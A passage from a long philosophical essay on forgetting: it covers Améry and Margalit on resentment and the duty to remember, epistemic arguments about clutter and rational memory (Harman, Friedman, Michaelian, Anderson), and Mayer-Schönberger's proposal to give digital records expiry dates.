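If forgetting is good for people, they might hope to learn it. The literary historian Harald Weinrich proposed an art of forgetting to match the old art of memory, which taught orators to memorise speeches by placing images in imagined buildings. His idea has an ancient precedent in Cicero's story about the Athenian general Themistocles. When someone offered to teach him how to remember everything, Themistocles answered that he would rather learn to forget what he wanted to forget.

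Ricoeur sees no acceptable form for a technique of forgetting. The exact opposite of storing records would be writing to extinguish them, which reminds him of book burning. Weinrich, with Auschwitz in mind, could not support that. Ricoeur takes this as evidence that an art of forgetting can't be a separate project from the wish for a happy memory.

The anthropologist Marc Augé offers a gentler model in *Les Formes de l'oubli*, based on African rituals. In possession, people forget the present to return to the past. In games of role reversal, they suspend the past and the future to live in the present. In initiation, they forget the past to begin something new. Augé says it takes at least two people to forget, and the rituals do give a group a shared way to mark a change. But an initiate who takes up an adult role usually still knows that he was a child, so initiation may only change how much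 his childhood counts. Ricoeur worries that trying to forget may produce endless remembering, as it does for the narrator of Proust's novel.

Ricoeur therefore ends with a forgetting that involves no technique or effort. We ordinarily remember with concern, keeping ourselves open to the past and feeling answerable to it, but he imagines a memory that has become carefree. He takes the idea from Kierkegaard's reflections on the Gospel passage about the lilies of the field and the birds of the air. In Kierkegaard's example, a troubled man becomes absorbed in watching them, forgets himself and his worry for a while, and learns something about himself without trying to.

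This man loses his worry, though he may still know everything that caused it. Ricoeur calls this a memory that both forgets and does not forget. He adds that it can only be a grace note to the work of remembering and mourning, so it cannot replace that work. Marta would still know exactly what her colleague said but would find one day that it no longer troubled her. This is close to the ease Nietzsche admired in Mirabeau, except that Mirabeau had forgotten the insults as well as losing the grievance. Ricoeur gives no instructions for reaching this state, and he could hardly do so, because anyone who keeps checking whether she still cares has not yet reached it.

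## The moral case for refusing to forget

Ricoeur hoped that a painful memory might one day stop troubling the person who has it. The essayist Jean Améry thought some victims would be right to refuse this relief. He answered Nietzsche in his 1966 essay "Resentments", writing as a survivor of Gestapo torture.

### Améry's objection to healing

Améry was an Austrian Jew, born Hans Mayer in 1912, who fought in the Resistance and survived Auschwitz. *Revolt against Time* (Feller, 2023) describes how Améry felt in step with the world just after the war, when Germany lay in ruins. His resentment came later, as West Germany grew rich and rejoined the Western nations. By the 1960s he was at odds with most Germans and with fellow Jews who were willing to forgive.

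Améry accepts that time heals psychological wounds much as it heals cuts, and that other people welcome this because they want to get on with the future. But he denies that being natural makes this healing right. Literary Hub's *What Germany Can (and Can't) Teach America About Reparations and Evil* quotes his claim that human beings have the right to disagree with every natural occurrence, including "the biological healing that time brings about". He wrote that a moral person demands the annulment of time.

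Améry knew that nobody could undo the past, but he wanted the people responsible to change. He said that his resentments existed "in order that the crime become a moral reality for the criminal", a remark quoted in Trauma and Philosophy's *Holocaust Remembrance (1)*. A former camp guard might admit every fact about the camp and still think of it as something that happened long ago. Améry's example is Wajs, an SS man who used to beat him with a shovel handle and later faced a firing squad. Améry wanted to believe that Wajs, at the end, wished as much as he did that none of it had happened. He felt that, for that moment, he was no longer alone with the beating.

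Natural processes have no moral authority, but this alone proves little, since cuts also heal naturally and nobody has a duty to keep them open. Améry's argument also needs the premise that a victim may have an unanswered claim, which will lapse if she stops pressing it. Time then favours the perpetrator, as Feller puts it, since he only has to wait. So the argument is strongest when the guilty are alive and have admitted nothing, and it weakens once they sincerely confess.

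Nietzsche thought resentment distorts, because the powerless make up a flattering story about their own weakness. Marrades Millet (2005), in *Daño, resentimiento y verdad*, explains that Améry instead saw his resentment as an instrument of truth, a means of demanding that the torturers and their accomplices admit their crime. He had a point about West Germany, where many of those who had moved on had a less accurate picture of the past than he did. But resentment does not guarantee accuracy. If Marta stayed angry about her colleague's insult, her anger might keep the memory vivid, but she could not learn from it whether he had meant the insult.

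*The Ethics of Resentment* compares Améry with the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who held that resenting people is part of treating them as responsible, which is why we don't resent the weather. The comparison fits resentment against perpetrators well. Feller finds that Améry also resented time itself and a society that wanted to move on while enjoying what it had gained from the crime. Améry imagined a Germany that would reject everything it had accomplished under the Nazis, even the motorways. Germans born after 1945 did not commit the crimes, so resentment could not make them face something they had done, and at most Améry could ask them to notice what they had inherited.

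Readers disagree about how much Améry wanted revenge. *Trauma and Philosophy* holds that he wanted to keep Germans distrustful of themselves, and that revenge was not the issue. Feller thinks that for Améry only violent revenge could have ended resentment, and that it was too late for the victims to strike the blows that would have restored their dignity. The case of Wajs fits either reading, because Améry linked the change of mind he cared about to an execution.

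Améry acknowledged the damage resentment does about as bluntly as Nietzsche could have. The magazine Tablet quotes his admission that it "nails every one of us onto the cross of his ruined past". He added that it blocks the way to the future, which he considered the genuinely human dimension.

### Who owes remembrance to whom

A survivor can keep up his protest only while he lives. In *The Ethics of Memory*, Margalit (2002) asks whether anyone else is obliged to remember people and events from the past. He grew up with his parents' debate over this question. They spent the war in British-ruled Palestine and lost their large families in Europe. As he reconstructs it, his mother thought the remaining Jews should live as "soul candles", like the candles Jews light for the dead. His father answered that they were people, not candles, and dreaded a community governed from mass graves.

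Margalit bases his answer on a distinction between *thick* and *thin* relations. Thick relations, those between parents and children, friends, lovers or fellow countrymen, rest on a shared past. Thin relations hold between people who have little in common except being human. He calls the rules of thick relations "ethics" and the rules of thin ones "morality", and concludes that there is an ethics of memory but very little morality of memory. The book grew out of a newspaper story about an officer whom people criticized for forgetting the name of a soldier killed under his command, though a stranger who forgot the same name would have done nothing wrong.

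Margalit makes an exception for gross crimes against humanity, above all those that attack the idea of a shared humanity, as Nazi crimes did. Margalit holds that morality requires everyone to remember these, but he admits that it is unclear who should do the remembering, because humanity is not a community with common memories.

The distinction explains why people feel guilty about forgetting a dead friend but not about forgetting the millions they never knew. It helps less with wrongs that one group does to another, since the two groups may have only a thin relation. A reviewer in the Los Angeles Times (2003) complained that Margalit never considers whether care within a community sometimes depends on brutality towards outsiders. In such a community, people might remember their own dead but feel no duty to remember the people they killed, unless the killing was terrible enough to fall under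 Margalit's exception.

Jeffrey Blustein offers a way to fill this gap in *The Moral Demands of Memory* (2008), where he treats remembrance as part of taking responsibility for one's past. On this view, a duty to remember can come from what a person has done, however distant she is from the people she did it to. If Marta broke a promise to a stranger, she would still need to remember it to apologise, make amends or do better next time. The idea also supports Améry's demand on the perpetrators. It extends less easily to their grandchildren, who would first have to regard their country's past as in some sense their own.

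### Forgiving a wrong one still remembers

Margalit thinks a duty to remember is compatible with forgiveness, because forgiving does not require forgetting. He finds four pictures of forgiveness in the Bible: carrying a burden, cancelling a debt, blotting out a sin and covering it up. The last two matter most for his argument. A God who blots out a sin no longer remembers it, while covering up a sin leaves it in place but stops it from counting. Margalit compares blotting out to deleting a sentence and covering up to crossing it out, and he prefers crossing out, which leaves traces of the words under the line.

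Margalit's main reason is that people can decide to forgive but cannot simply decide to forget. A judge who tells jurors to forget a piece of evidence will only fix it in their minds, so judges tell them to disregard it. He thinks a person who forgives likewise commits to not using the injury as a reason to treat the offender coldly. He borrows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's term *exclusionary reason*, which means a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

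This seems too thin on its own, since someone could keep to such a policy for years while still seething. Margalit therefore adds that the forgiver must want to overcome her resentment. She can choose to begin this process but cannot guarantee that it will succeed. If it does, she still remembers what happened and how angry she was, but she no longer relives the anger. This gives Ricoeur's carefree memory a starting point within a person's control.

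Unlike Améry, Margalit considers resentment a poison. He denies that victims generally owe forgiveness to offenders, even repentant ones, but thinks they may owe it to themselves. Yet he thinks it would be hollow, if not hideous, to tell the mother in Ivan Karamazov's example, whose son was thrown to the dogs, that she ought to forgive the killer for her own sake. Telling her to forget if she can, so that she can carry on with her life, may be psychologically hollow, but he does not find it hideous. So even Margalit would let some people try to forget wrongs that they should not be asked to forgive. He denies any general duty to forget, because who we are depends partly on remembering what mattered in our lives.

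### Memory that feeds wars

Margalit warns that memory leads to revenge as often as to reconciliation. The war reporter David Rieff bases his case for forgetting on that danger. In *The cult of memory*, Rieff (2016) recalls visiting the Serb nationalist politician Vuk Drašković in Belgrade in 1993, during the Bosnian war. As Rieff left, a young aide pressed a folded piece of paper into his hand. It was blank except for a date, 1453, the year the Ottomans took Constantinople.

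Rieff argues in *In Praise of Forgetting* (2016) that what people call collective memory is mostly not memory at all. Nobody in Belgrade, for example, remembered 1453. In an interview with WNYC Studios, he distinguished history, which is about the past, from memory, which is about how we use the past for present purposes. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2016), he accepts that forgetting can wrong the past but thinks that remembering can also wrong the present.

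The historian James Loewen objected, in a note to History News Network's *The cult of memory*, that Rieff fails to separate true history from false. The "Lost Cause" version of the American Civil War, which glorifies the Confederacy, is false, so Loewen thinks people should replace it with accurate history rather than forget it. This objection works for the Lost Cause but not for the slip of paper, since Constantinople really did fall in 1453 and a true date can also serve as an incitement. But the anecdote does not show that memories of 1453 caused any fighting. Politicians who already want a war can usually find a grievance, and they might have used another date if people had forgotten this one.

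Rieff is also more cautious than his title suggests. In *The Power of Forgetting* (*Political Psychology*, 2017), Muldoon quotes him as recommending active forgetting only once the survivors of a great crime and their immediate descendants are dead. This brings him surprisingly close to Améry, who expected the forgetting that Rieff recommends but regarded it as a defeat. In *Jean Améry*, Auerbach quotes a passage from "Resentments" in which Améry predicts that the victims will soon be gone and asks people whose peace they disturb to be patient until then.

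### What Nietzsche's new admirers leave out

Rieff takes the phrase "active forgetting" from Nietzsche. Muldoon argues that Rieff and other critics of too much memory have borrowed the slogan and ignored the cruelty in Nietzsche's account. Nietzsche said that only what keeps hurting stays in the memory. Muldoon infers that someone can forget an injury only if it never hurt him or if he fears the pain of remembering it.

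Mirabeau is Muldoon's example of a man who feels no pain, much like the creditor in the *Genealogy* who is so rich that he hardly notices unpaid debts. But Nietzsche says such strong natures cannot take even their own misdeeds seriously for long. Their victims cannot make them remember, because nothing the victims do hurts enough. Muldoon thinks the modern state is in this position. Aboriginal Australians, for instance, have to rely on the state's willingness to recall what it did to them. A state can also forget on other people's behalf, as when President Pompidou pardoned Paul Touvier, a Vichy militia officer who had ordered the execution of Jewish hostages. Such forgetting is a privilege of the powerful, and Muldoon expects it to cause resentment rather than relieve it.

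Muldoon's example of forgetting out of fear is the Athenian amnesty, which the city enforced by executing a man who had recalled the civil war. Drawing on Freud, he suggests that the ban repressed grief and anger, and so left the Athenians guilty and obsessed with unity. He thinks the symptoms that critics blame on too much memory may come from forgetting. He also notes a difficulty for Rieff, because a ban on memory is most useful just after a civil war, when the victims are still alive and Rieff thinks we should respect their suffering.

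The point about misdeeds is the better half of the article because it closely follows Nietzsche. The diagnosis of Athens is speculative. Muldoon concedes that Athenians feared civil war long before the amnesty, and one execution is weak evidence of what everyone else secretly wanted. His two ways of forgetting also leave out digestion, by which Nietzsche thought a person could absorb something that had hurt them. Rieff could say he hopes for digestion over several generations, but he would need to explain how a whole people does it.

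### Giving up well-being for justice

Améry could be a counterexample to Nietzsche in two ways. He might show that an agent can act well without letting go of an injury, or only that some agents are right to give up their well-being for justice.

He travelled through Germany, wrote his essays and kept up an unpopular demand for years, which looks more like the memory of the will than like paralysis. Someone can therefore refuse to let go of a terrible wrong and still act purposefully. But he presumably forgot most everyday events, as everyone does, so his example doesn't refute Nietzsche's claim that action requires *some* forgetting.

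If acting well includes living well, Améry is a poor counterexample, because he says himself that resentment shut him off from the future. But his case does support the view that a protest can be worth making even when it harms the protester's health. People accept exhaustion, danger and grief for the sake of justice, and we do not usually think them mistaken because it made them unhappy.

It is less clear that Améry had to suffer so much in order to remember. A prosecutor can pursue a crime for decades without reliving it, and Margalit describes remembering a wrong after the resentment has faded. Améry could reply that prosecutors have the support of courts, while a victim whom hardly anyone wants to hear may have only his resentment to show that the matter is still open. That seems right about Améry's own situation, but it makes resentment a substitute for institutions that ought to exist,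 and he would need it less where they worked.

A Nietzschean could reply that Améry was not really a man of *ressentiment*, since he attacked his enemies openly in print instead of brooding in silence. This is partly true, but Améry insisted that he was still wounded and powerless. A Nietzschean could also reply that Nietzsche never wanted people to forget every injustice. Doolan points out that Nietzsche himself used history to attack Western morality and religion, so he can hardly have thought that the past should be left alone.

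The best reply is that forgetting one's own injuries differs from asking other people to forget theirs. Mirabeau shrugged off insults to himself, but his example does not entitle a government, or a neighbour who profited from the crime, to recommend the same to Améry. A Nietzschean can admire people who are able to forget what others did to them and still leave Améry free to refuse.

But this reply has a consequence that Nietzsche would not have liked. If each person's injuries are hers to forget, the person who caused them has no right to settle the matter by forgetting first. The Nietzschean has to stop counting a quick recovery from one's own misdeeds as a sign of health, at least while the victim still has a claim. Marta may forget her colleague's insult without asking anyone, but if she forgot Tomas's fellowship as easily, he would have every right to remind her.

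## Why a rational thinker should forget

Most of what people forget, such as lunches, bus times and door codes, has nothing to do with wrongdoing, so forgetting it excuses no one. Several philosophers and psychologists defend this everyday forgetting, arguing that people with limited time think better without most of what they have taken in.

### Keeping trivia out

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman asked how people with limited minds should revise their beliefs. He argued that a rational person need not believe everything that follows from what she already believes. Marta's belief that it is raining implies that it is raining or pigs can fly, that it is raining or pigs can fly or Paris is in Spain, and so on without end. Drawing these conclusions takes time, storing them takes up memory, and the more she stores, the harder it is to find anything useful. Harman's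 principle of *clutter avoidance* is that one should not fill one's mind with trivialities, meaning matters in which one has no interest.

Harman also defended people who have forgotten why they believe something. Marta is sure that Lima is the capital of Peru but has no idea where she learned it. On what Harman calls the foundations theory, she may keep a belief only if she still has good reasons for it, so she would have to give up this one and most of her others. Harman preferred a coherence theory, on which she should drop a belief only if she positively believes that her reasons for it were bad. She can then rationally keep the conclusion and forget the evidence, which keeps a great deal of clutter out of her memory. But if she discovers that an encyclopaedia she used as a child was full of errors, she can't tell which of her beliefs came from it.

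Clutter avoidance is mainly a rule about which beliefs to form. Michaelian extends it to beliefs a person already has. If trivial beliefs make a mind worse, removing them makes it better, and beliefs can become trivial as a person's interests change. He thinks clutter is bad because we care about the *ratio* of interesting beliefs to all beliefs. If two people share the same interesting beliefs and one also has many trivial ones, her set of beliefs is worse, even if the trivia never slows her down. He rejects the argument that clutter is bad because storage is limited. He argues that human long-term memory has no practical limit, partly because each new item gives later ones something to attach to.

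This is hard to accept. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota 2022) describes someone who still remembers that a burner on a stove she used to own ran a little hot. The belief no longer serves any purpose, but she isn't at fault for having it, and we might even praise her memory. The ratio view also implies that she could improve her mind by becoming interested in old stoves. Trivial beliefs seem to be a fault only if they get in the way of something.

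### Is evidence enough?

Jane Friedman drew a more radical conclusion from Harman's principle of clutter avoidance in "Junk Beliefs and Interest-Driven Epistemology" (2018). She calls a question *junk* for a person at a given time if settling it would serve none of her interests, and she takes the principle to forbid believing any answer to it. But people constantly have excellent evidence about junk questions. Marta, for example, could easily count the passengers on her train who are wearing brown shoes. If evidence were enough to require belief, or even to permit it, she could fill her mind with facts about shoes and be entirely rational. Friedman concludes that evidence alone can neither require nor justify a belief, and that what we ought to believe depends partly on what we care about. Anyone who keeps purely evidential rules must at least accept that our interests regularly override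 them.

Balcerak Jackson and colleagues reply with a case in which you have very good evidence that it will rain, and that your neighbour will take an umbrella to work if it does. The question whether she will take one crosses your mind. You don't care about the answer, but it is obvious, and nobody could reasonably criticise you for believing it. A defender of Friedman might say that any question you ask yourself thereby interests you. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues answer that "interest" would then have nothing to do with your aims or desires, and the principle would no longer make belief depend on practical matters.

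Balcerak Jackson and colleagues suggest that clutter avoidance is a rule about questions. People ought not to spend time on junk questions, but once they have asked one, they should answer it according to the evidence. This also fits an example Friedman uses elsewhere, in which you have limited time to count the windows of the Chrysler Building. She thinks you should not form beliefs about the people coming out of Grand Central Station nearby, even though you can see them clearly. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues point out that watching and wondering about these people has probably already made you lose count. Forming the belief at the end takes hardly any further effort.

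Buckley (2024), in *Against Evidential Minimalism*, supports something closer to Friedman's view. He imagines Katlyn, who is thirty-two, good at mental arithmetic and bored at home between jobs. A friend asks how many hours she has been alive. She could quickly work out that it is more than 200,000, but she doesn't bother. Buckley thinks no one could fairly criticise her. He infers that her evidence gave her no reason to form the belief, because real reasons are reflected in how people hold one another to account. Frank Hofmann objected that Katlyn does make a mistake, but an insignificant one. Buckley answers that people would then be making such mistakes constantly, and that failing to meet such a pointless standard doesn't show that the standard applied to anyone.

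Both examples are convincing and compatible. You may believe that your neighbour will take her umbrella, and Katlyn may ignore the number of hours, so evidence seems to permit such beliefs without requiring them. This conclusion is weaker than Friedman's, and weaker than Buckley wants, since he also argues against people who say only that evidence warrants belief. Trivial truths cause similar trouble for the rule that one should believe something if and only if it is true. Greenberg (2018), in *Should I believe all the truths?*, reports that defenders of this rule often reword it so that nobody has to believe every truth, and argues that many of these rewordings are mistakes.

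If clutter avoidance is about attention, it gives Marta no reason to forget trivia that is in her memory but that she isn't thinking about. The argument for forgetting has to be about what happens when she tries to remember something.

### A virtue between two vices

Michaelian's main argument is that good forgetting lies between two vices, forgetting too much and remembering too much, in the manner of Aristotle's virtues. People with amnesia show what is wrong with the first. His example of the second is Jill Price, whom researchers called AJ before she identified herself. She had hyperthymesia, as did the man whom Basu cites on forgiveness. She could say what she had been doing on every Easter for most of her life, but this ability did not help her in her studies or in daily life, and she spent much of her time recollecting the past.

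AJ's difficulties may have come from constant recall rather than from the amount she was able to recall. The psychologists who studied her suggested that she could not switch off the state in which present things act as reminders, so each memory set off several more. Michaelian replies that even without constant recall, her memory would be no improvement on a normal one, because most of the extra material is trivial. But if she recalled the trivia only when she chose to, her memory would be no worse than a normal one either.

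His general argument doesn't depend on her. A good memory has to be reliable, produce enough true beliefs and produce them quickly, and he argues that forgetting helps with all three. Outdated memories can make recall less reliable. After Marta's department moved to another building, she still remembered the old door code. For a while both codes came to mind, and when she was distracted she typed the wrong one. Her memory cannot directly detect that a record is out of date, but records she rarely retrieves are more likely to be old, and old records are more likely to be false. A memory that gradually puts unused records out of reach will therefore tend to lose false ones faster than true ones.

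Michaelian argues against overwriting the old code as soon as Marta learns the new one, because people often don't learn that their information is out of date, brains can't delete records instantly, and old information may become correct again. If the department moves back, Marta can recover the old code instead of learning it again.

Forgetting also keeps recall manageable. Searching takes time, sorting through the results takes more, and each result may start a new train of thought. Without forgetting, Marta might try to recall a colleague's phone number and remember every number he has ever had. The memories would mostly be accurate, but she would often give up before she found the right one. Michaelian therefore thinks the function of memory is to supply *currently relevant* information, in manageable quantities and in good time.

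A mind like ours would still need to forget even if it sorted its memories into compartments and searched only the relevant one. Michaelian argues that narrow compartments make it easier to look in the wrong one, and that any compartment will keep growing if nothing is ever forgotten. Better sorting would presumably reduce how much such a mind needs to forget.

A harder problem is that what someone has retrieved from memory in the past shows only what has interested her, not what would interest her if she thought of it or what it would be good for her to know. Marta may never think about the first-aid course she took ten years ago until somebody chokes at dinner. Michaelian first counts all these interests, but later suggests that only the questions people actually care about matter, since memory has no way of detecting the others. This makes his ideal closer to how human memory works, but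 also less demanding. A person who never cared about the promises she broke would forget them, and her memory would be working well by this standard.

Forgetting well may also mean something different for a group than for one person. Using simple computer simulations, Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2019), in *Don't forget forgetting*, showed that how a group's members forget can affect what the group achieves as much as how they share information. The simulated agents are much simpler than people, so the result shows only that this effect is possible.

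### Forgetting as something we owe one another

Basu takes up the moral reasons for forgetting, which Michaelian deliberately leaves aside. She holds that we can wrong people by what we believe about them, even if we never say it. If your mother thinks you have wasted your degree, on Basu's view you can complain about the belief even before she announces it at a dinner party, though the announcement hurts more. Basu also agrees with the philosopher Hilde Lindemann that other people's stories about us partly make us who we are, and she concludes that we owe it to one another to let go of stories that no longer fit. She says her parents would wrong her if they kept thinking of her in terms of the person they had expected her to become before she came out.

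Parents in this position could apparently do what they owe without forgetting anything. They need to stop believing the old story, but they can remember that they once believed it, and remembering might help them avoid a similar mistake with a younger child. Basu's argument is stronger when the information is true and still tempting to use. If Marta accidentally sees a colleague's medical file, she has no false belief to correct and can only try to stop thinking about what she saw.

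Basu thinks Marta has a *prima facie* duty to forget it, meaning a real duty that weightier considerations can override. If the file showed that the university was concealing a danger to its staff, the public's right to know might outweigh the colleague's privacy.

Margalit's point that people cannot simply decide to forget is an obvious objection to a duty to forget, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Basu answers, much as Walker does, that people have indirect control over what they forget, for instance by no longer tending a memory. She also cites experiments in which people managed to forget a list of words when researchers told them to. People will be unable to forget some things however hard they try, and in those cases they can only have a duty to try.

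In a footnote, Basu concedes that there might be no duty to forget if we could remember something without letting it affect us, though she would count that as siloing, which is a form of forgetting. Either way, the colleague can reasonably demand that his illness play no part in how Marta thinks about him and treats him.

### When to stop searching

The psychologist John Anderson turned the argument from limited time into a calculation. His *rational analysis* starts from the problem that memory has to solve and asks what the best solution would be, given the costs. Michaelian quotes the result from a later chapter that Anderson wrote with Lael Schooler. Let *p* be the chance that a stored item is the one a person needs now, *G* what she gains if it is, and *C* the cost of retrieving and considering it. Memory should try items in order of their expected value, *p* × *G* − *C*, and stop when

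*p* × *G* < *C*.

Suppose Marta can't find the key to the seminar room. She gains 20 points if she remembers where she put it and loses 1 point for each memory she considers. The chances below apply when she comes to each memory.

| Memory | *p* | *p* × *G* | *p* × *G* − *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting it in her coat yesterday | 40% | 8 | 7 |
| Putting it in a drawer last week | 15% | 3 | 2 |
| Lending it to Tomas last month | 6% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
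| Hanging it on a hook in the old building | 1% | 0.2 | −0.8 |

Her memory search should stop after the first three, because the cut-off is *C* divided by *G*, or 5 per cent. She will not think of the hook, although the record of it survives. On this analysis, what she should forget depends on what is at stake. If a colleague's emergency medicine were locked in the room, finding the key might be worth 200 points. The cut-off would then fall to 0.5 per cent, and the hook would be worth considering.

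Nobody makes this calculation consciously, but Anderson proposes that memory behaves as though it had estimated *p* from how often and how recently the person has used an item, and from how strongly her present surroundings are associated with it. The estimate is reliable only if past use is a good guide to future need.

Anderson and Schooler tested that assumption in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991). They studied words in *New York Times* headlines, words that adults said to children, and the names of people who had sent Anderson e-mail. In all three, the longer ago an item had last appeared, the less likely it was to appear again, and that likelihood fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Human forgetting follows a curve of the same shape, steepest in the first hours and days. Items that had appeared often were also more likely to return, just as people remember better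 what they have encountered often.

Suppose that, on such a curve, the chance of Marta needing a colleague's extension number is 20 per cent the day after she uses it and halves whenever the time since she used it doubles. It is 10 per cent after two days, 5 per cent after four and 2.5 per cent after eight. Under the stopping rule, with the original values of *G* and *C*, the chance falls below the cut-off after the fourth day. If the gain were ten times as large, it would stay above the cut-off until the fortieth.

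The match between the curves is impressive because the headlines and e-mails were not data about memory. The match makes it much less plausible that ordinary forgetting is just a defect, but it does not show that human memory evolved to fit this pattern. Many processes start fast and slow down, and a mixture of memories that each fade at their own steady rate would produce a similar curve. The fit also holds only on average. A memory that someone needs once in twenty years, such as how to help a person who is choking, will have a low *p* until she needs it.

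### Learning too much from the past

In *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (2017), Blake Richards and Paul Frankland gave a different reason for forgetting. They argued that the purpose of memory is to help us make good decisions, and that preserving information is only a means to this. Forgetting helps by reducing the influence of outdated information and by preventing what statisticians call *overfitting*.

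A model overfits when it follows the details of past cases so closely that it predicts new ones badly. Suppose the head of department has refused Marta's last three requests, each time on a Tuesday, wearing a grey jacket, when the budget was late. If she learned from every detail, she might wait for a Wednesday or a blue jacket. If the details faded and left only the general pattern, that he refuses people when money is short, she would do better next time. Richards and Frankland compare the fading of memories in the brain to techniques that keep machine-learning models simple so that they generalise.

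Someone who could recall all three meetings instantly might still draw the wrong lesson from them, so this argument applies even when retrieval is effortless. But overfitting comes from giving details too much weight, and one can avoid that without forgetting the details. A statistician keeps all her measurements and fits a simple line to them. If she later suspects that Tuesdays matter, she can go back and check. It may be harder for a brain to keep details without giving them too much weight, because the connections that store an experience also help to shape later behaviour.

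### If remembering cost almost nothing

Much of this case weakens if remembering takes less effort. In Anderson's formula, the cut-off falls along with *C*. If *C* were 0.1 points instead of 1, it would be worth Marta's while to think of the hook in the old building even in the ordinary case. If *C* were zero, any memory with the slightest chance of being useful would be worth trying. The formula therefore supports forgetting only as far as *C* justifies it, which agrees with Michaelian's concession that a mind without limits might not need to forget.

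Cheaper storage, however, does not reduce *C*, the resources needed to retrieve and consider an item. Even a very small *C* can add up. At a thousandth of a second each, checking a hundred million records one by one would take more than a day. A system could avoid this by estimating which records are likely to matter, but making the estimates also takes resources. Michaelian points out that every physical thinker has limited resources, so *C* may become tiny but will never be zero.

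A thinker can get most of the benefits that don't depend on *C* without forgetting. She can date her records so that she knows which are outdated, and give less weight to details if she is in danger of overfitting. Schooler and Ralph Hertwig found that forgetting can also help people guess which of two cities is larger. They often do well to choose the one whose name they recognise, which works only if they have forgotten, or never learned, the other name. But someone with a complete memory that took little effort to use could instead compare how often she had come across each name, which would be more informative.

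Basu's reasons are different because they concern the person remembered rather than the effort of remembering. If Marta could recall her colleague's medical file instantly and for ever, he would have more to complain about. The time and effort that remembering used to take protected him without anybody having to decide anything. Once remembering is easy, his protection depends on whether other people choose to leave the information alone.

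## The case for building forgetting into digital records

Ignoring information takes effort each time someone comes across it, and a file that nobody deletes stays available to the next person who looks. The information-policy scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argued in *Useful Void* (2007) that computers should therefore do some of the forgetting, and he developed the argument in his book *Delete* (2009). He favours *designed forgetting*, meaning deletion, expiry or fading deliberately built into record-keeping systems.

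### How remembering became the default

Mayer-Schönberger argues that for most of history, people forgot by default. To keep something, they had to write it down, file it and find it again, so they kept only what seemed worth the trouble. Cheap storage, search engines and worldwide networks made remembering the default. Marta can save two thousand holiday photographs in a few seconds, but picking out the fifty good ones would take her an evening, so she keeps them all.

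The book's first chapter, reprinted in VPM's *Excerpt* (2009), opens with two cases. Stacy Snyder, a trainee teacher, posted a photo of herself in a pirate's hat, drinking from a plastic cup, captioned "drunken pirate". Her university refused her a teaching certificate in 2006 because of the photo. She thought of taking it down, but search engines had already catalogued her page. In the same year, an American border guard looked up Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist who had crossed the border more than a hundred times. The guard found a 2001 article in which Feldmar mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s, and the United States barred him from entering again.

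Snyder's case has little to do with forgetting. As Rusbridge noted in *Remembering to forget* (2009), the photo was so recent that she would have remembered it anyway. Feldmar's is a better example, since his offence was decades old. But he had described it in a journal only five years earlier, and libraries would still have had the journal. He was harmed because a guard could find the article in a minute.

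Mayer-Schönberger thinks one harm of lasting records is that they shift power to companies and governments, which hold detailed files on people who have no comparable files in return. People who know this may censor themselves. In a 2010 Deutsche Welle interview, *Expiration date*, he admitted that he was careful about what he shared online and hated himself for it.

Lasting records also take away second chances. He told Big Think about a former prisoner whose new life fell apart when somebody at her son's school found her on a website of inmates' mug shots. Blanchette and Johnson had already made this argument in *Data retention and the panoptic society* (2002), which has a passage from Nietzsche's 1874 essay as an epigraph. They pointed out that American law deliberately provides for some forgetting. Bankruptcy cancels debts, for example, and the law limits the use of juvenile crime records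 and old credit reports. They argued that such forgetting benefits society as well as the individual, because a democracy needs citizens who act without fearing that every act will follow them for life. They added that a democracy must also hold people accountable, so it can't forget everything.

The argument that digital records harm judgment is the least convincing. Mayer-Schönberger holds that forgetting lets us generalise, and that constant access to a detailed past will make it harder to decide in the present. But ten years of stored e-mail will not distract someone unless she opens it or a program keeps showing it to her. The argument about power doesn't depend on whether people are reminded of their past, since an employer can search their records at any time.

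### An expiry date for every file

Mayer-Schönberger proposes giving digital records expiry dates. When someone saves a document, the computer would ask for an expiry date as well as a name, and delete the document when that date arrives. The user could choose two days or two hundred years, and change the date later. Search queries and purchases would have expiry dates too. Someone who buys a guidebook to Bali could tell the bookshop to base recommendations on that purchase for only two months, since they won't want more books about Bali after the trip.

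Mayer-Schönberger wanted both law and software to bring this about. IDM's *To be preserved for ever* quotes his 2007 proposal that the law should require software makers to make forgetting over time the default. In 2010 he told Deutsche Welle that a few large companies could set a standard by themselves and solve 70 or 80 per cent of the problem. The legal scholar Herbert Burkert, reviewing the book for Jotwell, stressed that Mayer-Schönberger offered expiry dates as one remedy among several, alongside privacy law and changes in people's habits.

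Mayer-Schönberger intended the expiration dates to influence people as much as to delete files. He hoped that choosing a date would remind us that most information loses its value. Jean-François Blanchette, who reviewed the book, traces this idea to the warnings that browsers gave when a website tried to install a cookie. The precedent is discouraging, because many people dismiss such warnings without reading them. If Marta chooses two hundred years every time, none of her files will expire in her lifetime.

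It also matters who chooses the expiry date. In the bookshop example, the customer chooses, but when Marta's employer writes a note about her, he saves the file and so chooses the date. Expiry dates would reduce his power over her only if the law gave her some say in the choice.

### Records that fade and make mistakes

Others wanted machines to forget more as people do. In 2006 the design researcher Liam Bannon argued that designers of everyday computing had concentrated on helping people remember and neglected forgetting, which he urged them to treat as a useful feature. A year later, Dodge and Kitchin, in *'Outlines of a world coming into existence'*, proposed in detail how to build forgetting into *life-logs*, which are digital archives of everything a person sees, hears and does.

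They proposed building into the life-log six ways in which human memory fails, identified by the psychologist Daniel Schacter. Suppose Marta's log records a journey across the city. The details would fade with time, and the sensors would miss some of them because they were off or pointing elsewhere. The log would sometimes fail to retrieve a detail that it could retrieve on another day. It would also introduce errors, such as recording that she had coffee at Caffè Nero when she had it at Starbucks, moving part of her route to a neighbouring street, or rewriting the trip to match her usual habits.

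Dodge and Kitchin feared that a perfect log would be available to police, insurers and employers, and would make people police themselves. An unreliable log would let people deny things and move on. But a false record can also incriminate someone. If a crime happens on a street where the log falsely places Marta, she will have to prove that her own archive is wrong. A log that faded and had gaps would give her most of the same protection without false entries.

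### Who loses when records disappear

The most obvious objection to expiry dates is that nobody knows in advance what will matter. A complaint about a colleague's temper may seem trivial until three other people make the same complaint. When asked about this in Big Think's *Should Information Have an Expiration Date?*, Mayer-Schönberger answered that people can change the dates. That helps only if someone realises that a record matters before it expires.

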